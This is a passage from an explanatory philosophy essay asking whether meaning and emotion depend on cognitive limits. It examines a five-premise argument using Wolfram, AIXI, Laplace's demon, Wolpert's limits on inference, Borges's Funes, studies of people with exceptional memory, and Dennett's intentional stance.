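# Do meaning and emotion depend on cognitive limits?

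## The question and the argument in five premises

Human minds are limited in what they can know, compute, remember and attend to. People cope with these cognitive limits partly by thinking in simplified concepts and partly by having emotions, which assess a situation faster than reasoning can. One argument holds that meaning and emotion depend on this simplification, so a mind without cognitive limits could not understand things, care about them or live meaningfully in the way people do. The argument bears on the philosophy of mind, the psychology of emotion and the theology of an all-knowing God, and parts of it appear in writing about artificial intelligence.

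When a woman thinks "my father", she picks out one man among billions and immediately has a rough idea of how to treat him, including what she can ask him for, what he will find funny and which subjects to avoid at dinner. She does this while knowing almost nothing about him as a physical object. A complete physical description of him would give the state of every particle in his body, but it need not contain the word "father". His brain alone would make the description enormous. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram estimates in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that a human brain has about 100 billion neurons with perhaps 100 trillion connections between them, and that around a billion of the neurons are firing at any moment.

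The physical facts may still include fatherhood. A description that went far enough back in time would cover her conception and every meal the two of them shared, and a sufficiently able reader could presumably work out from it that this man is her father. But nothing in it would mark these facts, out of all the others, as the ones that matter to her. A large part of the dispute is whether a mind that could work out everything from such a description would also grasp the man as a father.

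### What the words mean

"Meaning" has at least three senses that matter here, and Bennett (2023), who asks how a machine might compute meaning, concedes that the term has no good definition. In the first sense, a word or thought has meaning in that it is about something, as "my father" is about one particular man. The second, felt meaning, is a person's feeling that life makes sense, has purpose and matters. The third, meaning in life, is the value that philosophers ascribe to a significant life, as distinct from a happy or morally right one.

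The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised June 2026) reports fairly wide agreement that meaning in life comes in degrees and differs from happiness and rightness. Becoming an excellent dancer can add meaning to a life without making anyone more virtuous. A life inside Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that gives its user any pleasing experience, could be happy, yet very few philosophers think it likely to be meaningful. Felt meaning and meaning in life can presumably also occur separately. The machine's user might feel full of purpose, while Van Gogh could not feel whatever meaning his life gained from the reception of his paintings after his death.

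An argument that starts from what "father" means and ends with whether a life is meaningful must switch from one sense of "meaning" to another at some point, and that step needs checking. The switch would be easier to justify if, as some philosophers hold, asking about life's meaning is just asking whether and how a life is intelligible within a wider frame of reference. Making sense of one's father and having a meaningful life would then be closely related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this view with unifying many uses of the word, but also lists objections. The view fits badly with the intuition that meaning in life is good for its own sake, and with the possibility that something ineffable confers it. It also seems to place meaning in the interpretation of an act instead of the act itself. When someone rescues a child from a burning building, the rescue itself appears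 to have the meaning, however anyone later interprets it.

A concept is a representation that groups different things together and treats them alike for some purpose. Wolfram gives the example of "rock", a single symbol for many detailed images, and estimates that human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words of this kind. His *Observer Theory* describes observation in similar terms, as treating different states as equivalent. An emotion is a response, such as fear or grief, that evaluates its object and shapes attention, bodily state and action; philosophers disagree about whether it must be felt. A preference is a ranking of outcomes that guides choice, and it need not involve feeling. Someone can prefer the 8:15 train to the 8:40 and feel nothing about either. Caring goes beyond ranking outcomes. It means being invested in how something fares, as a parent is when sitting up all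 night with a feverish child.

### The argument

In these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. A mind with cognitive limits must represent the world through simplified concepts.
2. Things have their meaning for people under those concepts.
3. Emotions are simplified evaluations, and a mind needs them because it cannot work everything out.
4. A meaningful life requires such concepts and emotions.
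5. A mind without cognitive limits would have neither.

Therefore a mind without cognitive limits could not have a meaningful life.

This argument has no single canonical text. Its parts come from different writers, and a writer who supplies one may have no interest in the others.

Wolfram supplies much of premise 1. He argues that many systems are "computationally irreducible", meaning that the only general way to find out what they will do is to follow their rules step by step. A brain doesn't have time for that, but even irreducible systems have some regularities that allow shortcuts, and the brain's concepts pick out those regularities and ignore the rest. Psychology is the natural source for premise 3. In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*, Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) propose that emotions help a creature manage several goals at once when time and other resources are short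 and the world is only partly predictable. For example, when a person watching television alone at home hears a door open, fright interrupts the watching and prepares the whole system for escape, using a signal much cruder than a chain of reasoning about a possible burglar.

Premise 5 has the least published support. The closest is Wolfram's remark that a limitation in the architecture of human minds seems to lead to what people call conscious experience, and that removing the limitation would not produce "a mind like ours". He means specifically that the brain filters a mass of sensory data down to a single stream of decisions, and he makes no claim there about emotion or a meaningful life. He expects brains that are simply larger to have more concepts than human brains do and to go further in abstraction. Those brains would still be finite, but his expectation seems to conflict with the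 idea that minds use concepts to compensate for their limits and discard them as they get stronger.

The argument is valid, since premises 4 and 5 entail the conclusion by themselves. The other three premises support those two. Premise 5 is stronger than necessary. If a meaningful life requires both concepts and emotions, a defender only has to show that a mind without limits would lack one of them. A critic who accepts premise 4 therefore has to show that such a mind could have both.

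### Robots, hammers and fathers

*Would robots care about Meaning and Relating?* (Raemon, 2021), an informal essay on the web forum LessWrong, comes closer than most sources to linking meaning to cognitive limits. Raemon asks whether anyone understands meaning well enough to build it into a robot, and gives an openly tentative answer developed from another person's talk.

The robot plays StarCraft, a strategy video game. Its purpose is given, since it either wins or loses and receives a signal for the result. But it faces far more variables than it can consider, so it may have to invent concepts such as "enemy", "the early game" or "an economy", and it may become confused about whether units and buildings are really different kinds of thing. Humans have the same problem and a worse one, because evolution gave them a jumble of signals, such as hunger and lust, that only roughly track survival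 and reproduction. They therefore have to work out both what a tiger is and what all their activity is for, including how to trade their own survival against that of their children or their tribe.

Raemon then considers a hammer. A chimpanzee that finds one could kick it or try to eat it. If it discovers that the hammer cracks walnuts, it has learned to hold the handle and swing. Someone who also knows about nails and timber sees a more specific purpose, and may later realise that the odd hook on the back pulls nails out. Similarly, a person can relate to a father in many ways. A baby may poke him on the nose, which is appropriate for a baby. A medieval blacksmith's son can learn the trade by following his father's instructions, but will probably get nowhere by asking him about poetry. Raemon is unsure whether the two cases are only analogous or involve the same mental operation, and leans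 towards the latter.

These cases lead to a definition of a relationship as a set of schemas for interacting with something in ways that achieve one's goals. A schema for dealing with one's father helps, even if it can look confining, because reality is very complex and a person has, in Raemon's phrase, "limited compute for reasoning about what to do". It also helps the father, who has his own options to narrow down. Similarly, asking what one's job or life means is asking how one's high-level goals fit together in a way that is consistent, makes it easy to switch between tasks, and lets one confidently ignore irrelevant detail.

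An agent with unlimited computing power would not need help switching tasks or ignoring irrelevant detail, which are problems for a mind short of time and attention. It might still need help keeping its goals consistent, because it could calculate without limit and still want two things that exclude each other. The StarCraft robot has a limited mind and needs concepts, but it has no reason to wonder what everything is for, because it has one clear goal. People may therefore ask about the meaning of life partly because they have many goals and are unsure how to rank them, which is not obviously a shortage of computing power. Raemon does not discuss agents without limits, so a reader would have to add the step to premise 5.

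A commenter raised a different difficulty, that a life with well-integrated goals might still feel empty. The example was a person with a job, a house, a hobby or two, and a philosophy of life that ties them all together as one big game of getting ahead. The commenter would expect the emptiness to show as a tense melancholy. Raemon agreed that the account was insufficient and suggested that at least three things are going on when life feels meaningful: a person's purposes line up, they sense that what they are doing matters, and they feel vibrant or excited about it.

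The objection is stronger against Raemon's first account than against the five premises. Premise 4 makes simplified concepts and emotions necessary but not sufficient for a meaningful life, so someone could have plenty of both and still find life empty. But the objection does mean that an account of meaning must include feeling, so a defender cannot argue that meaning is a way of saving effort just because schemas save effort and meaning is a matter of having good schemas.

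Raemon's attempt to include emotion is openly speculative. Raemon suggests that emotions may be what certain feedback loops feel like from the inside, and suspects that someone designing a robot would ideally leave out the human sort. But evolution cannot plan more than one generation ahead, and it produced creatures with emotions. When those creatures later had to make long-range plans in confusing circumstances, they made meaning partly from their emotions.

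### Where a trait comes from and what it is

That last suggestion is about how people came to have emotions. It leaves open whether a mind with a different history and no cognitive limits could have them too. A trait has dependence of origin on cognitive limits if the limits explain why a creature came to have it, and dependence of nature if it could not exist in a mind without them.

A trait can outlive the need that produced it, as the sneer has. Darwin observed that a person who sneers uncovers a canine tooth on one side, a remnant of an action pattern in other mammals. Oatley and Johnson-Laird remark that in humans the expression may accompany a cutting comment but no longer prepares for a bite. Guessing, by contrast, means venturing an answer that one does not know, so a being that knew every answer could not guess, whatever its history.

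Premise 5 requires emotions and concepts to be like guessing, but Premises 1 and 3 most directly support the weaker claim that they are like the sneer. According to Premise 1, limited minds must simplify, but this is not evidence that only limited minds do. People who cannot afford a car may have to walk to the shops, but some car owners walk there too. In Oatley and Johnson-Laird's version of Premise 3, emotions are a biological solution to a problem of planning. A solution can outlast its problem and come to serve another purpose. They suggest that the sneer may have done this by becoming a signal that helps regulate aggression within a species.

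A defender has two obvious ways to close the gap. The first is to argue that an agent with no cognitive limits would have no use for concepts or emotions, and so would not have them. This shows at most that the agent would not have them, while the conclusion requires that it could not. It also assumes that an agent could have concepts or emotions only because they are useful. The second is to define emotions so that an evaluation counts as one only if it is a shortcut, replacing reasoning that the mind could not carry out. Premise 5 is then true of emotions almost by definition. But premise 4 must now mean that a meaningful life requires shortcuts in particular, and that a fully informed response to a father's death would not be an adequate substitute, even if it had the same hold on attention and action as grief.

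Suppose the woman who thinks of her father gradually came to know every physical fact about him. Her cognitive limits may well explain why she first thought of him as her father and never as an arrangement of particles. But premises 1 and 3 don't explain why the new knowledge should make her stop thinking of him as her father.

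## What a mind without cognitive limits would be

If the woman knew every physical fact about her father, her mind would still have limits. Suppose she wanted to know whether he would laugh at a particular joke on Sunday. In a deterministic world, the physical facts would determine the answer, but she would have to work it out from the state of every particle in and around him, and she would finish long after Sunday. She would also need enough memory to store all those facts and enough attention to pick out the few she was working on. "A mind without cognitive limits" can therefore mean a mind without limits on knowledge, speed, memory, attention, or some combination of these, and premise 5 may be true of some such minds and false of others.

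### Four kinds of limit

Limits on information restrict what reaches a mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* notes that human eyes detect light only between about 400 and 700 nanometres, so people can't see infrared or ultraviolet without instruments.

Limits on computation restrict what a mind can work out from the information it has. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives the example of someone who multiplies two huge prime numbers and truthfully tells a listener the product. Only one pair of primes yields that product, so the listener has all the information needed to find the primes but may be unable to calculate them.

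Memory limits what a mind can keep. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold seven items in short-term memory, plus or minus two, and later work suggests that the figure may be as low as four. The philosopher Cherniak (1983) remarks that almost everyone in his field has idealised memory, as if forgetfulness mattered only to teachers and engineers. Attention limits how much a mind can process at once. In an experiment described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people could track only about five identical objects in a field of ten.

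Removing one of these limits can leave the others in place. A daughter who remembered every conversation with her father word for word might never notice that he had contradicted himself, and she could still miss his bad mood because she was reading. But the limits are not wholly independent. Unlimited computation would be little use without a lot of memory for intermediate results, so removing the limit on computation also means loosening the limit on memory. An agent that could process everything at once would also not need to ration its attention. But unlimited computation would not remove the limit on information, because no amount of calculation will show what is inside a sealed box if the evidence fits several possibilities equally well.

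### Why finite minds need shortcuts

Twenty statements that can each be true or false have 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. Checking one combination per second would take about twelve days. Three hundred such statements have about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> combinations, too many for any physical process to check one at a time.

Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, shows how much computation it can take just to check whether a person's beliefs are consistent. One way to check is with a truth table, which has a row for every combination of true and false among the propositions that the beliefs involve. The beliefs are consistent if at least one row makes all of them true. Cherniak imagines a computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton. In 20 billion years, his generous figure for the age of the universe, it would check fewer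 than 2 × 10<sup>41</sup> rows. Beliefs that involve 138 logically independent propositions need more than 3 × 10<sup>41</sup>. Each additional proposition doubles the number of rows, so a computer a billion times as fast could handle only about 30 more propositions.

Truth tables are slow, and many sets of beliefs allow much quicker methods, but nobody has found a method that is quick for every set. The quicker methods exploit structure in the problem, as people do when they remember things. The eight words "catching, dog, apples, city, red, frisbees, park, yellow" are hard to memorise, but most people can manage them when they are grouped as "yellow dog, red apples, catching frisbees, city park". Eight random strings of letters can't be grouped by meaning in this way.

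The arithmetic partly supports premise 1, because it shows that a finite mind must leave most possibilities unexamined. It doesn't show that the mind must use concepts to do this. The mind could also save effort by copying its neighbours, for example.

### Four idealised minds

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every item at one moment, and could analyse them all. For this intellect, in the passage Wolpert quotes, "nothing would be uncertain". Laplace's demon, as later writers call it, has no limits on what it can know or compute about the physical world. It has little use for memory, since it could calculate both the past and the future from the present. Laplace describes only what the demon knows and doesn't imply that it wants or does anything, so it is an odd model for an agent.

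A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to its beliefs and revises them as evidence comes in. The ideal version is also logically omniscient: it knows everything that follows from what it knows. A common model of knowledge also has this property. It starts from a set of possible worlds and counts an agent as knowing something if it is true in every world the agent considers possible. If A implies B, then B is true in every world where A is true, so an agent that knows A also knows B. On this model, anyone who hears the product of two primes knows the primes, which Wolpert calls absurd. Probability theory has a similar effect, because it requires the agent to consider B at least as probable as A. The ideal Bayesian has no computational limit in logic, but it may know very little about the world, and would still need to look outside to know whether it was raining.

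The computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn to act well in any environment a computer could simulate. It acts in cycles. In each one it takes an action and then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its rule for choosing an action in a single line, which is easier to follow in two steps. The first step gives a weight, $w$, to every possible course of events. Here $a_1$ is AIXI's first action, $x_1$ is the observation and reward that follow it, and so on up to the last cycle, $m$:

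$$w=\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,x_1\dots x_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Each $q$ is a computer program that serves as a hypothesis about how the environment works, and $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The sum includes only programs that would respond to these actions with exactly these observations and rewards. For past cycles, these are the observations and rewards that AIXI actually received. A program $\ell(q)$ bits long has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, which halves with every extra bit, so simpler hypotheses count for more.

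The second step uses these weights to choose the action for the present cycle, $k$:

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)\,w$$

The bracket adds up the rewards, $r$, from the present cycle to the last one. Each sum to its left averages over what AIXI might observe and receive next, and each "max" picks the best action at that point. The sums and maxes alternate because AIXI will see the result of one action before it chooses the next. Finally, "arg max" returns the action to take now. Suppose one move remains and only two programs, one of 3 bits and one of 5, fit everything AIXI has seen. In the 3-bit program, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing, while in the 5-bit program the rewards are swapped. The left lever then scores 1/8 and the right lever 1/32, so AIXI pulls the left one.

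AIXI has unlimited computation and remembers its whole history. It does not need to ration attention, because it considers every program that fits that history. Its preference for short programs is an assumption about which worlds are likely, and it saves no effort, because AIXI considers the long programs too.

Yet Hutter describes AIXI as starting with essentially no knowledge of our world, so it has to learn about it from experience. A robot controlled by AIXI would have to learn to see and speak, and without a teacher it would run out of battery. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that nobody would want to be a passenger in a self-driving car operated by such an agent. Agents that start with knowledge of Earth can do better here, even if they do worse in other environments.

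The God of classical theism, the tradition of Augustine and Aquinas, comes closest to lacking all four kinds of limit. This God knows all truths without gathering evidence or calculating, and never forgets or overlooks anything. (Theologians disagree about whether there are truths about future free choices for God to know.) But he also lacks limits that aren't cognitive, since he cannot die or be harmed and has power over everything else. If he feels no fear, that may be because nothing can hurt him rather than because he knows everything. Anyone who uses God's emotional life to show how unlimited knowledge affects emotion has to separate these two explanations.

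A superintelligence, in the sense now common in writing about artificial intelligence, would still have cognitive limits. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) require it to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. They call it "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", because physics and the difficulty of some computations would constrain it. They treat AIXI as the upper end of the scale, which real systems can only approach. A superintelligence facing 300 independent yes-or-no facts would need shortcuts as much as a person does, so premise 5, even if true, does not imply that a superintelligence would lack concepts or emotions.

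### Whether an unlimited agent is possible

No computer could run AIXI exactly. It would have to find every program that fits the history, but some programs run forever without producing the next output, and no general procedure identifies all of them in advance. Hutter calls AIXI "limit-computable", meaning that a computer could produce a series of answers that eventually settles on the right one, but couldn't in general tell when it had settled. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls this the model's major drawback and constructs a version with bounds on running time and program length. This version has cognitive limits, however generous the bounds, though he argues that it is still more intelligent than any other agent with the same bounds.

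The perfect logician faces a similar obstacle. Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of standard predicate logic, whether it follows from given premises. Cherniak points out that ordinary philosophical models of rationality require an agent to decide this, and says he found no earlier discussion of the point. Both results concern procedures, so they don't rule out a mind that knows things without following one, as classical theists suppose God does.

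Laplace's demon faces another limit if it is part of the universe it predicts. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, treats anything that observes, predicts or remembers as a device that someone can set up to answer a yes-or-no question. For every such device, there is some question it cannot reliably answer correctly. One such question uses the set of all states the universe could be in at noon if the device's screen shows "yes" at 11 o'clock, as worked out from the laws of physics. Before 11, someone asks the device whether the universe at noon will be in a state outside that set. If the screen shows "yes" at 11, the universe will be in the set at noon, so the answer is wrong. If it shows "no", the universe will be outside the set, so that answer is wrong too.

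More computing power makes no difference, and neither does giving the device the correct answer beforehand. Having a second demon supervise the first doesn't help either, because the two together are just a larger device, with its own question that it can't reliably answer. Wolpert also proves that two devices cannot each reliably predict the other if each can be set up in any way regardless of how the other is set up. Suppose Bob has to say whether Alice is thinking "yes", while Alice has to say whether Bob is *not* thinking "yes". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right. *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* concludes that even a finite universe without chaos could not contain two scientists who were both infallible about it.

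These proofs are limited in scope. Wolpert himself says that Laplace was wrong only "in a limited sense". For any single question about the universe, there could be a device that answers it correctly. The proofs also depend on the device being inside the universe, so they do not apply to a God outside it. Even a demon inside the universe might know everything about the woman's father, as long as its answers did not affect him. A defender of premise 5 could therefore give up strict omniscience and ask about a demon that is ignorant only of some facts connected with its own answers. It is hard to see why such a small gap in its knowledge would make it need concepts or emotions.

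### What an impossible agent can still show

If a mind without limits is impossible, the argument's conclusion is trivially true, because a mind that cannot exist cannot have a meaningful life. The conclusion is interesting only if the lack of limits itself rules out a meaningful life, and imagining such a mind may help to test that.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers defend idealised agents by comparing them to the frictionless models physicists often start with. No real surface is frictionless, but the models still show how force, mass and acceleration are related. Critics ask whether an ideal knower would be an agent at all. If every conclusion is immediately available to it, it may never reason or infer anything, and nobody has experience of a mind like that.

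The comparison with friction works best if an agent without cognitive limits is physically impossible but not self-contradictory. We can then ask whether grief, for example, involves ignorance in the way that guessing does. If the description of the agent contradicts itself, what the agent supposedly feels or doesn't feel isn't evidence of anything.

A safer method is to imagine a series of finite minds with weaker and weaker limits, and ask whether emotion fades along the way. But every mind in the series could have emotions even if an unlimited mind had none. Regular polygons with more and more sides get closer and closer to a circle, for example, and each has more corners than the last, but a circle has none. The series would still show whether emotion weakens as minds get stronger, which matters for real minds.

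### Limited agents without an ideal

In *Bounded Agency*, Millgram (2019) argues that philosophers should stop treating limited agency as a defective form of ideal agency, and that they shouldn't try to describe ideal agency at all. He understands an agent as something that stays on course. A ball kicked across a car park may stop because of the wind or because children pick it up, but a person walking to a car steers round the children and gets there anyway. Agents also have to withstand good reasons to change course. For example, a friend of Millgram's who decided to protect some time for leisure has to hold on to it when an injured colleague needs someone to cover a class.

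How well a way of deciding what to do works depends on the agent's surroundings. People who act only on their goals have nothing to guide them when those goals stop making sense, like a courtier who lives for his standing among the nobility until a revolution abolishes it. Planners do well in orderly societies but badly in failed states. People who do more of whatever feels good can find new goals when the old ones lapse, but they are prone to addiction. An ideal agent would have to decide well in all surroundings, so it would sometimes have to replace its whole way of deciding what to do.

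Millgram doubts that anyone understands what a mind without cognitive limits would involve. In Woody Allen's film *Zelig* (1983), a man fits in wherever he goes. In a hostile society he would have to conform out of fear, but in an early kibbutz he would have to conform out of enthusiasm for an ideal. When his reasons change so completely, it is unclear in what sense he still has the same stake in fitting in, or is still pursuing the same thing.

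AIXI looks like a counterexample because it follows one formula in every computable environment and always pursues reward. But if its rewards stopped depending on what it did, every action would score the same and the formula would give it no reason to choose one over another, leaving it in much the same position as the courtier. An all-knowing agent is a stronger objection to Millgram, because it would know which environments it was going to meet and wouldn't need to be ready for every possible one. Also, nobody can explain how an endlessly adaptable agent would keep its purpose, but that doesn't prove it couldn't.

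Millgram's other point is a stronger objection to the five premises. According to Millgram, hardly anyone's preferences are orderly enough for "the best option" to be well defined, so a rule of thumb need not be, as people often describe it, an easier substitute for the correct calculation. Someone might buy the first house that is good enough because comparing every house on the market would take too long, but even the full comparison might not identify a best one. Premise 3 says that a mind needs emotions because it cannot work everything out, but for some decisions there may be nothing to work out. If the woman both longs for her father to move in with her and dreads it, she could foresee every consequence of either choice and still have no ranking of them.

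## Whether concepts exist only because minds are limited

In Jorge Luis Borges's short story "Funes the Memorious" (1942), a young man named Ireneo Funes injures his head in a fall from a horse and can no longer forget anything. It bothers him that the dog he saw from the side at 3:14 should have the same name as the dog he saw from the front at 3:15. Reconstructing a whole day from memory takes him a whole day. The narrator suspects that Funes isn't very good at thinking, because to think is to forget differences and to generalise.

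If the narrator is right, people have the concept "dog" because they lose most of the detail that distinguishes one dog from another, and a mind that lost nothing would have no such concept. It would presumably have no concept "father" either, only an enormous number of separate glimpses, such as a man at breakfast or a man looking for his glasses. Lacking these concepts would be enough for a defender of premise 5, even if such a mind had emotions.

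### The cost of detail

Rate-distortion theory, which goes back to Claude Shannon's work on communication in the 1940s, gives this idea a mathematical form. It identifies the least detail that a representation must keep if errors are to stay below a given level. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, use the theory to compare human concepts with those of language models. They write the trade-off as a sum, and the best representation is the one that makes the sum as small as possible:

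$$R+\lambda D \;=\; I(X;\hat X)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat X)]$$

Here $X$ is the situation and $\hat X$ is the mind's representation of it. The rate, $R$, is the number of bits the representation carries about the situation, written $I(X;\hat X)$. One bit answers one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The term $d(X,\hat X)$ measures how bad it is to rely on the representation when the situation is really $X$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages this over all situations to give the distortion, $D$. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the number of bits worth using to avoid one unit of distortion. When bits are scarce, $\lambda$ is low and a crude representation may be best. Only errors would matter if using more bits had no drawback.

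Suppose a caretaker will have to open one of eight doors, all equally likely. Each door has its own key, and the caretaker can carry only one. A colleague who knows which door it will be sends a one-bit message in advance, such as "upstairs" or "downstairs", which divides the doors into two groups of four. The caretaker can choose only one key for each possible message, and so will have the right key for only two of the eight doors. A second bit raises this to four, and a third to all eight.

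Now suppose that one key opens all four upstairs doors and another opens all four downstairs doors. One bit is then enough to choose the right key for any door, and further bits don't improve the choice.

| Bits in the message | Doors opened, eight different keys | Doors opened, two keys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 1 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 2 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 3 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

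(Shannon's theory also covers long series of messages packed together. With eight different keys, an average of one bit per door could then yield the right key about 63 per cent of the time. But this is no help to a caretaker who has to act on each message as it arrives.)

When there are eight keys and the message can hold only one bit, it leaves out something the caretaker needs to know. This is forced simplification, and it ends once the message can hold three bits. When there are two keys, the message leaves out which of the four upstairs doors it will be, which the caretaker doesn't need to know. This is goal-relative abstraction, which drops only detail that makes no difference to a given goal, so the caretaker loses nothing by it, however much room the message has.

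A mind without cognitive limits would not be forced to simplify. With two keys, it could represent the doors without error in one bit or in three, and since it would have no need to save bits, it would have no reason to prefer either. The mathematics therefore supports premise 1, that limited minds must simplify, much better than premise 5.

A concept such as "father" probably leaves out some details that matter and others that don't. If a woman assumes that her father will hate her new tattoo because fathers generally do, and he loves it, her concept has left out something she needed. But when she wonders whether the man at the door is her father, the number of hairs on his head wouldn't matter to her even if she knew it.

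A defender could reply that whether a detail is irrelevant depends on the goal. Someone who comes to repaint one of the upstairs doors needs to know which one. A mind with unlimited capacity could sort the doors differently for each job, whereas the woman uses the same word, "father", when she chooses a present, fills in a medical form and decides whom to ring in a crisis. All-purpose concepts like this may well be a compromise people make because they can't manage a separate concept for every purpose. But a mind that sorted things differently for each purpose would have more concepts than people do.

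### People who forget very little

The only cognitive limit Funes lacks is forgetting. He still needs a day to think through a day, so he has no time to compare thousands of glimpses of dogs and work out what they have in common. A mind with unlimited computation could make that comparison without forgetting any of them. The narrator also treats ignoring a difference as forgetting it. A vet may know every dog she treats by name and still ignore their differences when she gives them all the same rabies vaccine.

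The real person most like Funes was probably Solomon Shereshevsky, whom the Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied over many years. Mecacci (2013), in *Solomon V. Shereshevsky*, traces Shereshevsky's fame to Luria's 1968 book *The Mind of a Mnemonist*. Luria could find no clear limit to the number of items Shereshevsky could repeat. It made no difference whether the items were words, nonsense or numbers, as long as there was a pause of two or three seconds between them.

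Some of his difficulties resemble those of Funes. Edublox, a tutoring company, quotes his complaint that people's faces were hard to remember because they were "so changeable". He also struggled with poetry, because each phrase set off a vivid image that the next might contradict. Waggish, a literary blog, quotes him on the words "infinity" and "nothing". He felt he had to see a thing to grasp its meaning, and he could not see either.

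A reviewer of Luria's book in The New York Review of Books points out that the man's memory was only part of what made him unusual. He also thought in extraordinarily concrete terms. His trouble with abstraction may therefore have come from being unable to keep images out of his mind, rather than from being unable to forget. Being unable to keep images out would be a severe limit on attention.

People with highly superior autobiographical memory are a better test, because they don't seem to think in this way. They can recall something from nearly every day of their lives since late childhood, without using any deliberate technique. Talbot, Convertino and colleagues (2024), in *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, reviewed twenty studies of them, eight of which concerned a single person. Researchers have identified almost a hundred such people since 2006. When they asked one young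 man about dates from his own life, 98 per cent of the details he gave that they could check were correct.

This ability is surprisingly narrow. In one experiment, researchers chatted with participants about their lives and told them a story in return, for instance about seeing a gun on campus. A week and a month later, people with this kind of memory were excellent at recalling what they themselves had said, but they recalled the researchers' story no better than anyone else. They generally score in the normal range on tests of intelligence, language, and creative and critical thinking, though they tolerate ambiguity less than other people do. None of this suggests that remembering thousands of days prevents them from generalising, but with such small groups a real difference could easily go unnoticed.

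The evidence about their emotional lives is mixed. Jill Price, the first person studied, described her memory as "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting", and Medical Xpress (2013) reports that bad memories were always there to trouble her. According to the same article, later research showed that people like her live much like everyone else. Talbot and colleagues collected less reassuring findings. In one group of thirty, the average score for obsessive symptoms was 31.75, close to the 33.3 typical of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Another group had raised anxiety, although two of the men studied individually had no psychiatric symptoms.

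An exceptional memory does not seem to weaken emotion. People with exceptional memories report strong feelings about as often as others do. They are also no better than others at predicting how they will feel about an election, or at remembering six months later how they felt.

People with highly superior autobiographical memory also remember things that never happened. Patihis, Frenda and colleagues (2013), in *False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals*, gave twenty of them and a comparison group several tests of false memory. In one, participants studied lists of related words and then had to recognise them. Someone who studies "bed", "rest" and "tired" may wrongly remember seeing "sleep", and both groups made this kind of mistake. The groups were also equally likely to report having seen nonexistent footage of a plane crash. After receiving misleading information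 about a slideshow, the people with exceptional memories made slightly more errors overall than the comparison group. The sample was small, but Patihis told National Geographic that this would have mattered more if one group had shown no false memories.

Patihis and colleagues suggest that even these people reconstruct the past instead of replaying it. The word lists are also evidence about concepts, because someone who wrongly remembers "sleep" has noticed what the other words have in common, which Funes supposedly could not do.

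Neither Shereshevsky nor the people in these studies had an unlimited mind, or even an unlimited memory. Shereshevsky remembered lists extremely well but had trouble remembering faces, while the others remembered their own lives extremely well and most other things normally. All of them had ordinary limits on how fast they could think. These cases undermine the idea that concepts depend on forgetting, but they cannot show what would happen if a mind no longer needed shortcuts to reason.

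### Martians on Wall Street

The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested a case in which that need disappears. In it, Martians are so intelligent that people are to them what a simple thermostat is to an engineer. They can comprehend Wall Street particle by particle and know days in advance where the Dow Jones average will close. They never need to think of a broker as believing or wanting anything.

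Nozick meant this as an objection to Daniel Dennett's theory of belief. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. An observer can work from its physical make-up, or from what it is designed to do, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the time they set. The observer can also treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and holds that anything whose behaviour can be reliably and extensively predicted this way really has beliefs. The Martians seem to show that people have beliefs only for observers who need this shortcut. If so, the concept of belief exists because minds are limited.

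Dennett replies that the Martians could miss something objective. They might watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers as he dials and every vibration of his vocal cords as he speaks. But the market would have gone on in the same way if he had moved his fingers differently or if another broker had placed the order. Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern. Similarly, someone who has studied one spark plug in great detail doesn't understand the engine unless they realise that other devices would work in the same socket.

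He also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband says he is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among many other things, that the car will brake at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. To a Martian without the concepts of belief and desire, the human's success would look like magic.

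In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, whether or not anyone can find that description. His example is a set of grids, each made of 900 black or white dots that form five black bars, with varying numbers of stray dots. Listing every dot in a grid takes 900 bits. If there are few stray dots, a shorter description says that each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, and then lists the exceptions.

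His larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three will be on, and any other cell will be off. This rule produces shapes that travel across the grid, and in principle someone could arrange such shapes into a working computer that plays chess, using around ten trillion cells. An observer could predict the computer's next move by following every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out White's best move.

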